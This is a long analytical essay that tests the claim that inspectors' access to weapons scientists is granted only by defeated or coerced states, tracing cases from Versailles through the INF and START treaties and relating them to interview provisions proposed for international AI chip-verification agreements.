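# Why inspectors' access to weapons scientists has mostly been imposed on defeated or coerced states

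## What access to people means and what the claim says

In arms-control inspections, foreign or international officials enter a country to check that it is keeping a promise about weapons. They mostly check physical things, by counting missiles, weighing nuclear material and comparing buildings with the government's drawings. Governments resisted even that for a long time. The United Nations' disarmament research institute traces the wider acceptance of inspections to the Soviet policy of glasnost in the mid-1980s and treats the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as the turning point (UNIDIR, 2023). Since then, the major agreements have made on-site inspection a main part of verification.

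Personnel access is any right of foreign or international inspectors to learn who works on a controlled technology and to question them. The best-known cases are Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991, and both countries had just lost a war. Such cases led to the claim that states let foreign inspectors question their scientists only after a defeat, under threat, or when they are giving up the programme anyway, and that states of equal standing do not agree to it with each other.

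The claim now matters in practice because people who design treaties on artificial intelligence want to include interviews. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include human intelligence or interviews to locate hidden computing capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls interviews "a precedented measure". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of chip factories, including employee interviews, as highly feasible within a year. These judgements are mostly about technique, and Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly set aside legal and sovereignty frictions. A precedent set in a defeated Iraq may carry very little weight in negotiations between the United States and China.

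### Why buildings are not enough

A secret programme can hide its sites underground or in buildings that look like something else, but it still needs trained staff, and they know what they did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for questioning people on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without a leak. It counts the contributors named in the papers on some prominent AI models, which total 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. It also distinguishes interviewees from whistleblowers, who reveal information on purpose. An interviewee may reveal it by accident, because a false story has to survive detailed questions and agree with what everyone else says.

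People are also useful because documents and equipment often make no sense without them. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a recorded discussion from an American government laboratory, veterans of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work in Iraq describe a design for a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The inspection team included some of the world's best centrifuge experts, but they could not make the details fit together. Iraq took two years to produce the man who could explain the design, and he did so in five minutes. One veteran thinks that early access to the right people would have cut about four years' work on the centrifuge programme to about four months.

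That is an inspector's recollection, and inspectors can be expected to favour more access. It also comes from a defeated state, so although it helps show what interviews are worth, it doesn't show whether an equal state would allow them. Interviews can also fail. Baker and colleagues concede that a violator could confine the secret to a small, well-vetted group under surveillance, and that automation may reduce the number of people who need to know.

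Chips are a promising place to try the idea because few people can make the advanced ones. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the output of AI chips, and inspectors watched every known chip factory, or fab. The obvious way to cheat would be to run an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no covert fab could make frontier AI chips today, given the size and complexity required, but that one becomes feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls. It would need skilled workers. Leading-edge production takes more than 2,000 tightly coordinated steps, according to Chiang's *TSMC Arizona yields depend on Taiwan's on-site experts*. Karsten and Koslosky's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026) cites an industry survey in which firms said that engineers new to the field typically need one to two years of extra training. Even TSMC,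 the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips, sent more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan to support its Arizona plant, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). Smuggled equipment would not remove the need for experienced staff. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, by Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), argues that possessing a machine cannot transfer the trial-and-error experience needed to reproduce and run it. A treaty's inspectors would therefore have reason to care about chip specialists, the engineers and scientists whose skills are essential to making advanced semiconductors. If a large group of them disappeared, that would be a clue to a hidden fab, and any one of them could tell inspectors where they had been.

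### Declarations, interviews and five questions

Inspectors may know who the specialists are without being able to talk to them. A personnel declaration is a state's report of the people in a programme. It may be a headcount (340 engineers at a plant, for example) or a list of names. A headcount lets inspectors compare a plant's staff with its output and notice when the number drops. If they have names, they can also follow a person from one year to the next and decide whom to ask for. A foreign recruiter or intelligence service could use the names in the same way, which is a fair reason for a government to provide only the headcount.

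The names in a declaration can also be false. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype lithography machine in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. Lithography machines print the circuits on chips, and only ASML sells the kind that prints the finest circuits. Reuters' anonymous sources said that recruits received identity cards under false names, and that one recruit recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases. The sources thought the machine would have been nearly impossible to build without these veterans. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that the prototype had made no chips, and *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) judged in October that China remained well behind. No arms-control treaty covers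 the project. But a state that already issues aliases to its chip specialists could list those aliases in a declaration, and inspectors with only the list to go on would have trouble noticing.

An interview right lets inspectors question individuals, not only the government's representatives. A briefing by an official is not an interview in this sense, even if the official used to be an engineer. A state might give inspectors a list of names but forbid questions, or let them question whoever is on shift without ever providing a list.

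Interview rights vary so much that the term alone is not very informative. They differ in whom inspectors may question, about what, where, and with whom present, and in what happens after a refusal.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer named Ilse Varga runs the etching line at a chip fab called Norhaven. The country's government has declared that the plant makes chips for cars. Inspectors have noticed that Varga and thirty of her colleagues were away from the plant for seven months last year.

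| Question | A narrow rule | A wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom? | Varga, if her government puts her forward | Varga or anyone else the inspectors name, including people who have left Norhaven |
| About what? | The etching line and the plant's declared output | Her working life, including the seven months |
| Where? | A meeting room at Norhaven | A place the inspectors choose, possibly abroad |
| With whom present? | Her manager and government officials | Nobody from her government or her firm |
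| What follows a refusal? | The inspectors write it down | The treaty counts it as a breach by her government |

The officials in the narrow version are in-country escorts, people from the inspected state who accompany inspectors wherever they go. A private interview is one with no representative of the interviewee's government in the room. Much managed access falls between the two columns. It consists of agreed limits on what inspectors see, hear or record, which protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, such as Norhaven's process recipes. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting sensitive information by limiting interviews to a narrow, agreed set of questions. That is sensible, but its usefulness depends on how the questions are worded. A list that covers only the etching line leaves out the seven months, which are the reason for talking to Varga at all.

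The answers also affect one another. A private interview is worth little if the government chose the interviewee. Scientists interviewed abroad may still not feel free to speak. One of the veterans in the PNNL discussion never had much faith in the plan for interviews outside Iraq under Security Council Resolution 1441, because the scientists would have left their families behind.

Refusal is a difficult case because Varga might decline for reasons of her own. The same veteran recalls an Iraqi who really did not want to meet the inspectors, while his own officials kept apologising for him. A rule that blames the state for every refusal would have punished Iraq for that man's choice, but if refusals had no consequence, any government could block interviews by claiming that its engineers did not want to talk.

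### Peers, coerced states and volunteers

The claim depends on who grants the access. Two states are peers if neither can force inspection on the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were peers, and the United States and China are peers now. Because the definition concerns only force, peers may be very unequal in wealth or technology.

A coerced state is one that accepts inspection after defeat, under occupation, or under a binding Security Council order, sanctions or the threat of force. Iraq in 1991 met several of these conditions. Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to accept unconditionally the removal or destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and related facilities (Huxsoll, 2016, *On-Site Inspection Measures and Interviews*).

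Voluntary rollback is a state's own decision to end a weapons programme and show inspectors that it has done so. The standard example is South Africa, which disclosed in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Such a state can be unusually open with inspectors because it wants outsiders to believe it and has no live programme to protect. It also asks for nothing similar in return, whereas peers normally insist on reciprocity, the rule that each party grants the same access it receives. Its openness is therefore weak evidence of what two peers with active programmes would accept.

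Some real cases don't fit these categories neatly. Russia in the early 1990s was poor and needed Western help, but it had thousands of nuclear warheads and nobody could have forced it to accept inspectors. It was a peer by the definition, though one less able to refuse. Libya itself announced in 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programmes, while American sanctions were still in force, so it meets the definitions of both a coerced state and a voluntary rollback.

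Some pressure can be found behind any state's agreement to inspections, so if any pressure counted as coercion, the claim could never be wrong. A fairer test is whether, before the state agreed, the other side could have imposed the inspection or controlled something the state would have lost by refusing, such as sanctions relief. If neither was true, the case counts as one between peers, even if the state was weakened. If the answer is mixed, as with Libya, the case should carry little weight for or against the claim.

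### A strong form and a weaker one

In its strong form, the claim is that peers never grant each other interview rights. This is false if any rule in force between peers lets one side's inspectors, or an international body's, question individuals on the other side. The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to contain such a rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that the treaty gives inspectors an explicit right to interview a facility's staff, and the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. Anyone defending the strong form has to argue that this right has no effect in practice.

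The weaker form of the claim is that peers grant only narrow, supervised interviews. In terms of the five questions, the inspected state has a say in who is interviewed, the questions stay close to the declared site or activity, a government representative can attend, and a refusal has only minor consequences. This would still allow some of what the AI proposals call for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, expects international interviews to be limited and to serve mainly as spot checks on what each country's own authorities report.

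Refuting the weaker form would require a reciprocal arrangement between peers that let inspectors choose people by name and question them in private, or ask about work well beyond the site they were visiting. Treaty text granting either right would seriously weaken the claim, and a record of inspectors using that right would refute it. Conversations at scientific conferences and an engineer's explanation of a machine during a tour do not count, because no rule entitles the visitor to ask.

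The weaker form of the claim would also fail if coerced states gave inspectors no more access than peers did. If inspectors in defeated countries also spent most of their time with chosen spokesmen while officials listened, then narrow interviews are what inspectors get everywhere, and defeat explains much less than it seems to. Testing this means comparing what Germany and Iraq conceded on paper with what inspectors obtained there.

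The lack of an interview right in a treaty also needs to be read with caution, because it may mean only that nobody asked for one. Peer states barely admitted inspectors at all before 1987, and a treaty that limits missiles can be verified mostly by counting them. Better evidence comes from negotiations in which one side proposed to question the other's people and the other side struck the proposal out.

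## Germany and Japan after defeat, 1919 to the 1950s

### A defeated government that stayed in office

Germany kept its own government after losing the First World War, and under the Treaty of Versailles inspectors put their questions to that government. The treaty created three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, the navy and the air force, to supervise German disarmament. Article 205 entitled them to travel "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable (*Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, in the annotated edition from the US State Department's Office of the Historian). Germany paid about 28.8 million gold marks for the commissions and a follow-up committee on aviation.

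The treaty gave them much less access to people. Germany had to attach to each commission a qualified representative who would supply or procure whatever information and documents it required. An Allied officer could demand the details and a model of a torpedo, but no article obliged the engineer who designed it to answer questions. Article 172, which went furthest into technical knowledge, gave Germany three months to disclose how it had made its wartime explosives and poison gases, but even that duty fell on the government rather than the chemists.

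The treaty did regulate people in bulk. Its military section, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Peace Treaty of Versailles*, opens with a chapter on effectives (soldiers under arms) and cadres (the officers and staffs around whom an army can expand). The army could have 100,000 men, of whom at most 4,000 could be officers, so checking the limit meant counting people. Germany specifically had to notify the military commission of its munitions depots, fortress guns and arms factories, but it did not have to submit a list of officers. The commission could still have asked for one, because a general clause entitled it to any information it thought necessary.

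Only the air commission had an explicit right to a personnel declaration, "a list of the personnel belonging to all the German Air Services", which most naturally means a list of names. But the list covered an organisation that the treaty was abolishing, and it left out the designers at private aircraft firms. For those firms, Germany had to provide only a list of establishments.

The Office of the Historian notes that holders of war material were uncooperative from the start. After French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, German officials stopped working with the inspectors, and visits largely ceased for the rest of the year. Germany also moved some of its rearmament abroad. In a 1959 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, the British MP Anthony Kershaw recalled that Germany had rearmed on Russian soil, "far from the prying eyes of the Western democracies". From 1925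 German pilots trained at a secret school in Lipetsk, in Soviet Russia, although Article 179 forbade Germany to send military missions abroad. Visits to German aerodromes could not have revealed this, and a list of serving officers would probably have missed it too, because the army formally discharged the pilots before they left. Inspectors would have had to ask the pilots' former colleagues where they had gone.

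The Allies withdrew the military commission on 31 January 1927, the day they and Germany settled their remaining disputes over fortifications and war material. Diplomacy seems to explain the date better than German compliance. Germany had signed the Locarno treaties, which guaranteed its western borders, in 1925 and joined the League of Nations in September 1926. Its new partners found it awkward to keep sending officers to inspect German factories.

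So defeat alone did not give inspectors the right to interview weapons scientists. This is a problem for any version of the claim that treats all defeated states alike, and it is relevant to Iraq, whose government also survived its defeat in 1991.

### Occupation: detention, registers and headcounts

In 1945 the Allies ruled Germany and needed no one's permission to talk to its scientists. Their teams had started work before the surrender. That March, Colby and Goudsmit (1945) described the German research council in *Reichforschungsrat*, written for Alsos, the American mission investigating Germany's atomic programme. The Allies soon held the leading physicists as well as the documents.

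From July 1945 to January 1946 British intelligence held ten German scientists, among them Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. The captors had chosen the men, moved them abroad and cut them off from any German official. Hidden microphones recorded the scientists' conversations, including their disbelief on 6 August at the news that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. The British government kept the transcripts secret until 1992.

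Access to scientists can hardly go further than secretly recording them in detention, though this isn't an interview. The British bugged the house because they expected the men to talk more freely among themselves than to an interrogator. But the detention also gave the group months to agree on an account of the past. Max von Laue, one of the ten, later wrote that a shared version of why Germany had built no bomb took shape in conversations at the dinner table. Anyone who questioned them separately afterwards might have heard consistent answers and drawn the wrong conclusion. Baker and colleagues think collusion is hard for a large group, but it was much easier for ten men in one house.

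The Allies could not detain every researcher in Germany. To control the rest, the Allied Control Council, the four-power body that governed the country, issued Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, in April 1946. The law banned military research and confined all other research to establishments that the local zone commander had authorised. It applied to universities, industrial companies and institutes. Applied nuclear physics was first on its schedule of prohibited subjects.

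Article VI said that all "research and technical personnel employed in a research establishment shall be registered" with the zone commander. The English text does not specify what the register had to contain, but the French text, which the Control Council printed alongside it, requires an *état nominatif*, a list by name. The register was a full personnel declaration that covered technicians as well as famous professors. Each establishment also had to file a technical report every four months, naming the person in charge of its work and giving enough data for competent outsiders to verify the results.

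The law let zone commanders take "all steps, including inspection" that they considered necessary. This wording was broad enough to cover interviews, although the law had no clause on them. Refusing to cooperate was dangerous because the Control Council made directors and heads of units responsible for compliance, and a military court could punish a violation of any provision with prison, hard labour or, in serious cases, death.

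Article VI also provided that past work on weapons was not in itself a ground for dismissal or punishment, although the law removed senior scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis. A chemist who had worked on nerve gas could therefore register without automatically losing his job. Inspectors who want honest answers about an old programme have good reason to copy that rule, and they would give up very little by doing so.

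German laboratories filed reports for disarmament control, and the CIA's *Research Establishments* lists a complete set from the American zone for 1946 to 1948 as available on loan from the agency's library. The reports thus became intelligence material while the United States was recruiting German scientists for its own weapons programmes. Occupied Germany could not prevent this, whereas a state of equal power could have refused to hand over its scientists' names.

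In Japan the Allies governed through the existing Japanese authorities, so they issued their rules as orders to Tokyo. General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters sent the first one less than three weeks after Japan signed the surrender. Among many economic instructions, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *SCAPIN-47* (1945) required a report on every laboratory and research institute in the country, with its location, owner, facilities, all projects since 1940 and "number of employees". It asked for no other information about staff. Laboratories had to report on their work every month and stay open to Allied inspection at all times. The order also banned research on separating uranium isotopes.

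A year later, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers used a standard form in *SCAPIN-1203* (1946) to ask each laboratory for the names of its chief scientist, section heads, part-time consultants and the people in charge of each project. The laboratory reported everyone else only as numbers, in three groups: engineers and scientists, technicians, and other staff. For each group it gave the previous total, additions, losses and present total.

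The form is a sensible compromise between a headcount and a full list of names, and later treaty drafters could use it. If a laboratory lost thirty engineers in six months, the form would show the loss and name the section head to ask. The instructions also required the person directly in charge of a project to write its report, which is about as close as these orders came to questioning individuals.

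The control soon loosened. The Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *SCAPIN-984* (1946) made the monthly reports half-yearly. According to the attached file memo, officials thought that the monthly reports had little value and were an unnecessary burden. The memo divided the laboratories among sections of the headquarters, whose staff would visit when they saw a need, sometimes with help from a technical intelligence company. In May 1949, *SCAPIN-47/1* (1949) reduced the reports to one a year. According to its file memo, Japanese scientists had cooperated so well that close surveillance was no longer necessary. That was the occupiers' own judgement, and they also wanted less paperwork. The laboratories had their own reason to cooperate, because an agency had to comply with the reporting rules before it could do any research.

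The occupation texts required names and headcounts but did not set out any right to interview. The occupiers did not need a written right to ask questions, because nobody could stop them.

### West Germany becomes an ally

The Western powers gave up this position in stages. When the Federal Republic was founded in 1949, they kept control of disarmament and "related fields of scientific research", along with a right to request and verify information (Federal Register, 1949). Five years later they wanted a West German army to help them against the Soviet Union.

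The Paris protocols of October 1954 brought West Germany into what became the Western European Union, a defensive alliance with Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries. In the protocol text at CVCE (2003), an archive of European integration, the seven governments replaced the founding treaty's wording about steps against a renewed German policy of aggression with a phrase about promoting European unity. They also created an Agency for the Control of Armaments. It checked that no member exceeded agreed levels of heavy weapons on the European mainland, and that West Germany kept a promise not to make atomic, biological, chemical and certain other weapons on its territory.

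West Germany was partly coerced and partly a peer when it accepted these checks. It wanted to end the occupation and join NATO, and the occupying powers could delay both. The checks that applied only to Germany are therefore a mixed case, like Libya's disarmament. The checks on weapons levels are better evidence because they also applied to France, Italy and the Benelux countries, and nobody could have forced inspection on France.

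Article 5 of the agency's regulations of May 1956 gave inspectors at arms plants "the right to question the management of the unit or their deputies", according to *Protocol tot wijziging en aanvulling* (1960) in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series. At military sites they could question whoever was in charge. Ten years earlier, a zone commander in occupied Germany had been entitled to the name of every laboratory technician.

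The other conditions were also restrictive. *Control of Arms*, a press report of October 1954 in Papers Past, had reported that inspectors would make snap checks with free access on demand. The regulations instead required five working days' notice to the national authorities, who could send officials along. The agency's director could ask them not to warn the plant, and in special cases could shorten the notice, but had to leave the officials enough time to join. Inspectors could visit only the parts of a factory that were subject to control.

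By 1956, long before the Chemical Weapons Convention, several states of equal standing had formally granted an international body the right to conduct interviews. This counts against the strong form of the claim, but not heavily, because the states were allies and a depot commander represents the government anyway. The manager of a private firm does not, but the agency turned out to need the firm's consent. These rules fit the weaker form of the claim almost exactly.

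In practice, inspections were narrower still. The agency had about fifty staff, some twenty of them technical experts, and carried out 325 on-site checks in its first eight years, according to the Western European Union's *Note d'information sur l'Agence pour le contrôle des armements de l'UEO* (1964). Three experts usually went together, and in most cases one was a national of the country being inspected. They introduced themselves to the managers, explained why they had come, went through the account books and asked for site plans or technical data. Then they counted the weapons in stock, or a sample of them. When they were looking for a banned weapon with no civilian use, they searched for signs of production. The note's account of a visit does not mention inspectors questioning the workforce.

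British ministers were satisfied with the results. In the 1959 debate Robert Allan, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that inspectors had checked stocks at 22 military depots and 11 arms factories in 1958. In West Germany the inspectors had looked for forbidden warships and guided missiles in the two previous years and turned to aircraft plants in 1959. According to Hansard, they had found no breach of the treaty.

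The agency was less satisfied in private. In the spring of 1958 it held practice inspections at a munitions plant in the Ardèche, the naval arsenal at Cherbourg and the Dassault aircraft works near Bordeaux. French representatives outnumbered the three inspectors each time, with six in the Ardèche. They had prepared the visits in great detail, and they closed some areas at Cherbourg and Dassault as secret. The inspectors learned nothing about a planned nuclear submarine except that construction had not begun. Relations were very friendly, but only because the inspectors had "acquiesced in the limitations", according to the Western European Union's *Report on the inspection exercise in factories in France in spring 1958* (1958). The report was marked secret, so there was little reason to flatter anyone in it.

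In *Arms control*, the historian Jenny Raflik finds the same pattern at a higher level. France had wanted the agency as a reassurance about German rearmament, but most of the trouble came from France and Britain. France refused to put its nuclear weapons under the agency's supervision. Britain had excluded its home territory from the agency's controls from the start, and then classed its depots on the European mainland as NATO facilities to limit access to those too.

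Raflik also describes a gap that factory inspections could not have closed. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left it free to help make them elsewhere. In November 1957 the French defence minister, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, proposed to his German counterpart that German researchers work alongside French scientists in France. The alliance learned of the related Franco-German-Italian agreement only after ministers had signed it. As with the pilots at Lipetsk, people could go abroad while the inspectors watched the buildings, and the agency had no list of scientists to show who was missing.

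### The tribunal that never sat

Private arms firms worried instead that their secrets would leak. Inspectors could read their commercial documents, and a firm had no remedy for a leak because the agency, as an international body, was immune from lawsuits. Lord Lansdowne, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that until this changed, the agency had to inspect arms companies "only with their agreement" (Hansard, 1960). The 1956 regulations appear to give inspectors a strong right to question managers of private firms, but inspectors could use it only if the firm let them in.

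In December 1957, the seven member governments of the Western European Union (WEU) signed the *Convention on the WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments*, which provided for a tribunal of three independent judges. The WEU's council would draw the judges by lot from a list with one national of each member state. A person or company could claim compensation if inspectors exceeded or abused their authority, and could demand the return of documents that inspectors had wrongfully taken. If no judge shared the claimant's nationality, a judge who did would replace one of the three.

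The convention would also have helped the inspectors. If someone blocked an inspection, or seemed likely to, the agency could apply to the tribunal's president. Once satisfied that the inspection order followed the published rules, the president would direct the national authorities to get the inspectors into the plant, and no court or ministry in that country could stop it. Much like a search warrant, this power covered entry to premises but not the questioning of managers, so a manager who let the inspectors in and then said nothing would have faced only whatever penalties his own state had enacted.

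Under Law No. 25, a laboratory director who obstructed the control of research risked hard labour. Eleven years later, his counterpart at an arms firm could expect access to a judge, damages and the return of his documents. By then the other states needed West Germany's consent, and the same protections had to cover firms in France and Italy, which had never been under Law No. 25. The agency also had to offer due process in exchange for compulsory access. American lawyers later raised a similar problem about inspections of private firms under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

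British MPs became impatient, mostly with the West German government. In May 1960 William Warbey asked whether the business was "just a farce" if West Germany had not yet ratified the convention, and the minister said no (Hansard, 1960). A year later Edward Heath, then a Foreign Office minister, described the convention as a way to give surprise inspections "a proper legal basis" (Hansard, 1961).

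The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning measures to be taken by member States* (1957) shows that Britain ratified in July 1960, West Germany in July 1961, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg by the end of 1963, and Italy in 1966. France was the only signatory that never ratified. The convention needed every signatory's ratification to enter into force, and the database leaves the date of entry into force blank. By March 1971 the agency had made about 850 on-site checks, always with advance warning to the national authorities. The Western European Union's updated *Note d'information* (1971) still described what the tribunal would do once every member had ratified.

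## What the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other, and explanations for the limits

While seven allied governments in Western Europe argued over whether inspectors could question an arms firm's manager, two Americans made much bolder proposals for the superpowers. They thought the best way to catch a violation might be to find someone who knew about it.

### Proposals to use what people knew, 1958 to 1961

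Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, edited *Inspection for Disarmament* in 1958. For the study, teams of specialists worked out how they would secretly make weapons under a disarmament treaty, which showed what inspectors would have to look for. The book also proposed "inspection by the people", which is closer to whistleblowing than to interviewing. Governments would tell their citizens, including scientists and engineers, that reporting a violation to international inspectors was lawful and a duty.

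In a 1961 essay, Lewis Bohn proposed that inspectors question leaders, officials and scientists in both countries about violations, possibly with a lie detector. Bohn was an analyst who had worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force. He called the method non-physical inspection and reasoned that even if a government hides a weapon, these people will still know it exists. As written, the proposal gave each country the same right to interview the other's people, and it went further than anything the Allies had written into the Treaty of Versailles.

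No government adopted either idea. A lie detector that gave false alarms could make an honest government look guilty. A Soviet engineer who reported his own government to foreigners risked a treason charge, even if the treaty promised to protect him. Compulsory questioning of Americans also raised constitutional problems, which the lawyer Louis Henkin examined in a study published the same year as Melman's.

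Both governments also worried about losing secrets to inspectors who only looked at sites. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote a 1951 report in which the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. The CIA recommended limiting inspections, even though it thought only inspections could assure Soviet compliance. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations also noted that inspections were necessary but would reveal information harmful to security. Governments with these worries about site visits were unlikely to let foreigners interrogate their officials.

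Melman and Bohn were thinking about general disarmament, under which inspectors would have to search a whole country for hidden weapons, but the superpowers later settled for limits on things they could see from a distance. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough to check the limits without inspectors.

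Neither Melman nor Bohn spoke for a government, and negotiators never had to remove an interview clause from a draft treaty. The fate of the two proposals is therefore only weak evidence of what peer states will refuse.

### Questions go to the escort

American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The treaty gave inspectors the right to ask questions, but not to choose who answered. If something at a site was ambiguous, they could ask the in-country escort to clarify it, and the escort had to provide whatever was necessary to do so.

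The escort had to include representatives of the site, so an engineer from the plant could easily have answered an inspector's question. But his government would have picked him as part of its delegation, which makes the exchange a briefing rather than an interview. If the answer did not settle a question about an object or a building, the escort photographed it at the inspectors' request, and the dispute went into the inspection report.

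The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, restricted inspectors' conversations more than the INF Treaty did. Under START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors "shall communicate with personnel of the inspected Party only through the in-country escort". The INF Treaty's general rules for inspections had no such explicit ban. START kept the right to request clarification, again "promptly through the in-country escort", but weakened the duty to answer. The escort now had to provide "clarifications that may be useful in resolving questions and ambiguities".

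American and Soviet inspectors could not choose whom to interview. They questioned the other government's representatives at the site they were visiting. An unsatisfactory answer led to a photograph and a note in the report. This was reasonable for a question about an object such as a crate, but it would not have helped them find out where an engineer had spent the last seven months.

Under START, each side could list up to 400 inspectors and 300 resident monitors, and had to give each person's full name, date and place of birth and, if available, passport number. The other side could reject a monitor just by deeming that person unacceptable. The inspectors had no comparable list of the people who built the missiles. The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* mentions interviews in a clause on journalists who want to speak to the inspectors.

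Inspectors also could not use cameras and had to ask the escort to take pictures. They travelled at the escort's discretion, and even the drivers who took resident monitors around the local area counted as members of the escort. Most inspections lasted no more than 24 hours, though the escort could agree to extend them by up to eight hours. At least two inspectors on each team had to speak the host's language, so a shortage of interpreters does little to explain the ban on direct conversation.

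New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, kept the escort in charge of inspectors' movements. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* also made counting easier. Each side had to put a permanent unique identifier on every long-range missile and heavy bomber and give the other side the data. During a visit, inspectors could read the identifiers from a spot the escort chose and compare them with that data. An inspector who could match a missile to its entry in a database had little reason to ask a technician about it.

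Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reported "no successor in sight". The two largest nuclear arsenals therefore have no formal monitoring arrangement, for the first time in decades, and no rules on whom an inspector may speak to.

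### Thirty people at a factory gate

The most intrusive part of the INF Treaty was a permanent foreign presence at one factory in each country. Thirty Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian monitors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the Americans watched every departing truck to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile.

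The monitors were needed because Votkinsk also assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, and some of its parts looked like the banned missile's from outside. The monitors had to tell the two missiles apart without learning much about the permitted one. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor the United States devised to show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

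Most vehicles did not raise even that question because they were too small to hold a missile. START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* defined an object as large enough to contain a missile only if its length, width and height each reached 97 per cent of the specified size. A measured weight or dimension was acceptable if it was within three per cent of the figure the other side had declared. Two teams that distrusted each other could agree on such a measurement and sign it, but an engineer's account of his work would have been much harder to certify.

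Living near the plant did not give INF monitors a right to talk to people. They could travel up to 50 kilometres from it, but only for leisure and with the escort's permission. They presumably got to know some of the people they met, but if one of those people said something interesting, the monitors had no right to follow it up.

Monitors at the Votkinsk gate could confirm that no SS-20 left the plant, but not whether some of its designers had moved to an undeclared factory elsewhere. They had no staff list, so they could not tell if someone was missing. This gap was tolerable for missiles because those built at a second factory would also have needed test flights, transport and bases, and satellites had a fair chance of spotting some of these.

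### Bargaining power, and what the treaty data can show

Four reasons could plausibly explain why the superpowers gave each other extensive access to missiles but little access to the people who made them. First, neither could force the other to accept more. Second, interviews might have exposed too many unrelated secrets. Third, inspectors may not have needed interviews. Fourth, demands for interviews may arise mainly after a hidden programme is discovered, which had not happened with these missiles. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about other cases.

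If bargaining power is the main reason, interview rights should widen as the gap in power widens and shrink as the inspected state recovers. West Germany fits this pattern well. The Allies had broad access to researchers during the occupation, but by 1956 this had shrunk to questioning managers and commanders. The pattern is a poor fit for Germany after 1919, when defeat produced no explicit right to question its weapons scientists.

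Equality between the superpowers cannot by itself explain why inspection did not extend to people, because it evidently did not prevent intrusive inspection of objects. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensive their verification was. START came first with 58.69, followed by New START with 56.84 and the INF Treaty with 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Iran accepted under heavy sanctions, scored 48.82. Wan and colleagues attribute the superpower treaties' strong verification to "political symmetry", meaning that each side had the incentive and the ability to demand rigorous checks from the other.

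The ranking depends on how the team weighted six variables: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions on monitoring by satellite and similar means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. None of them measures whether inspectors could question anyone. A treaty could score well while forbidding all conversation, as START in effect did.

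The scores draw on a database that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre built. It covers arms-control agreements since 1817, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. For a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed the database's 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, which come from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. The parties themselves carried out 95 per cent of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, while an international body carried out 47.4 per cent of those in multilateral treaties.

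Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements. They found that international bodies tended to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items. International bodies also carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, which follow a suspicion. An inspector with a suspicion has more reason to interview people than one who is confirming a count.

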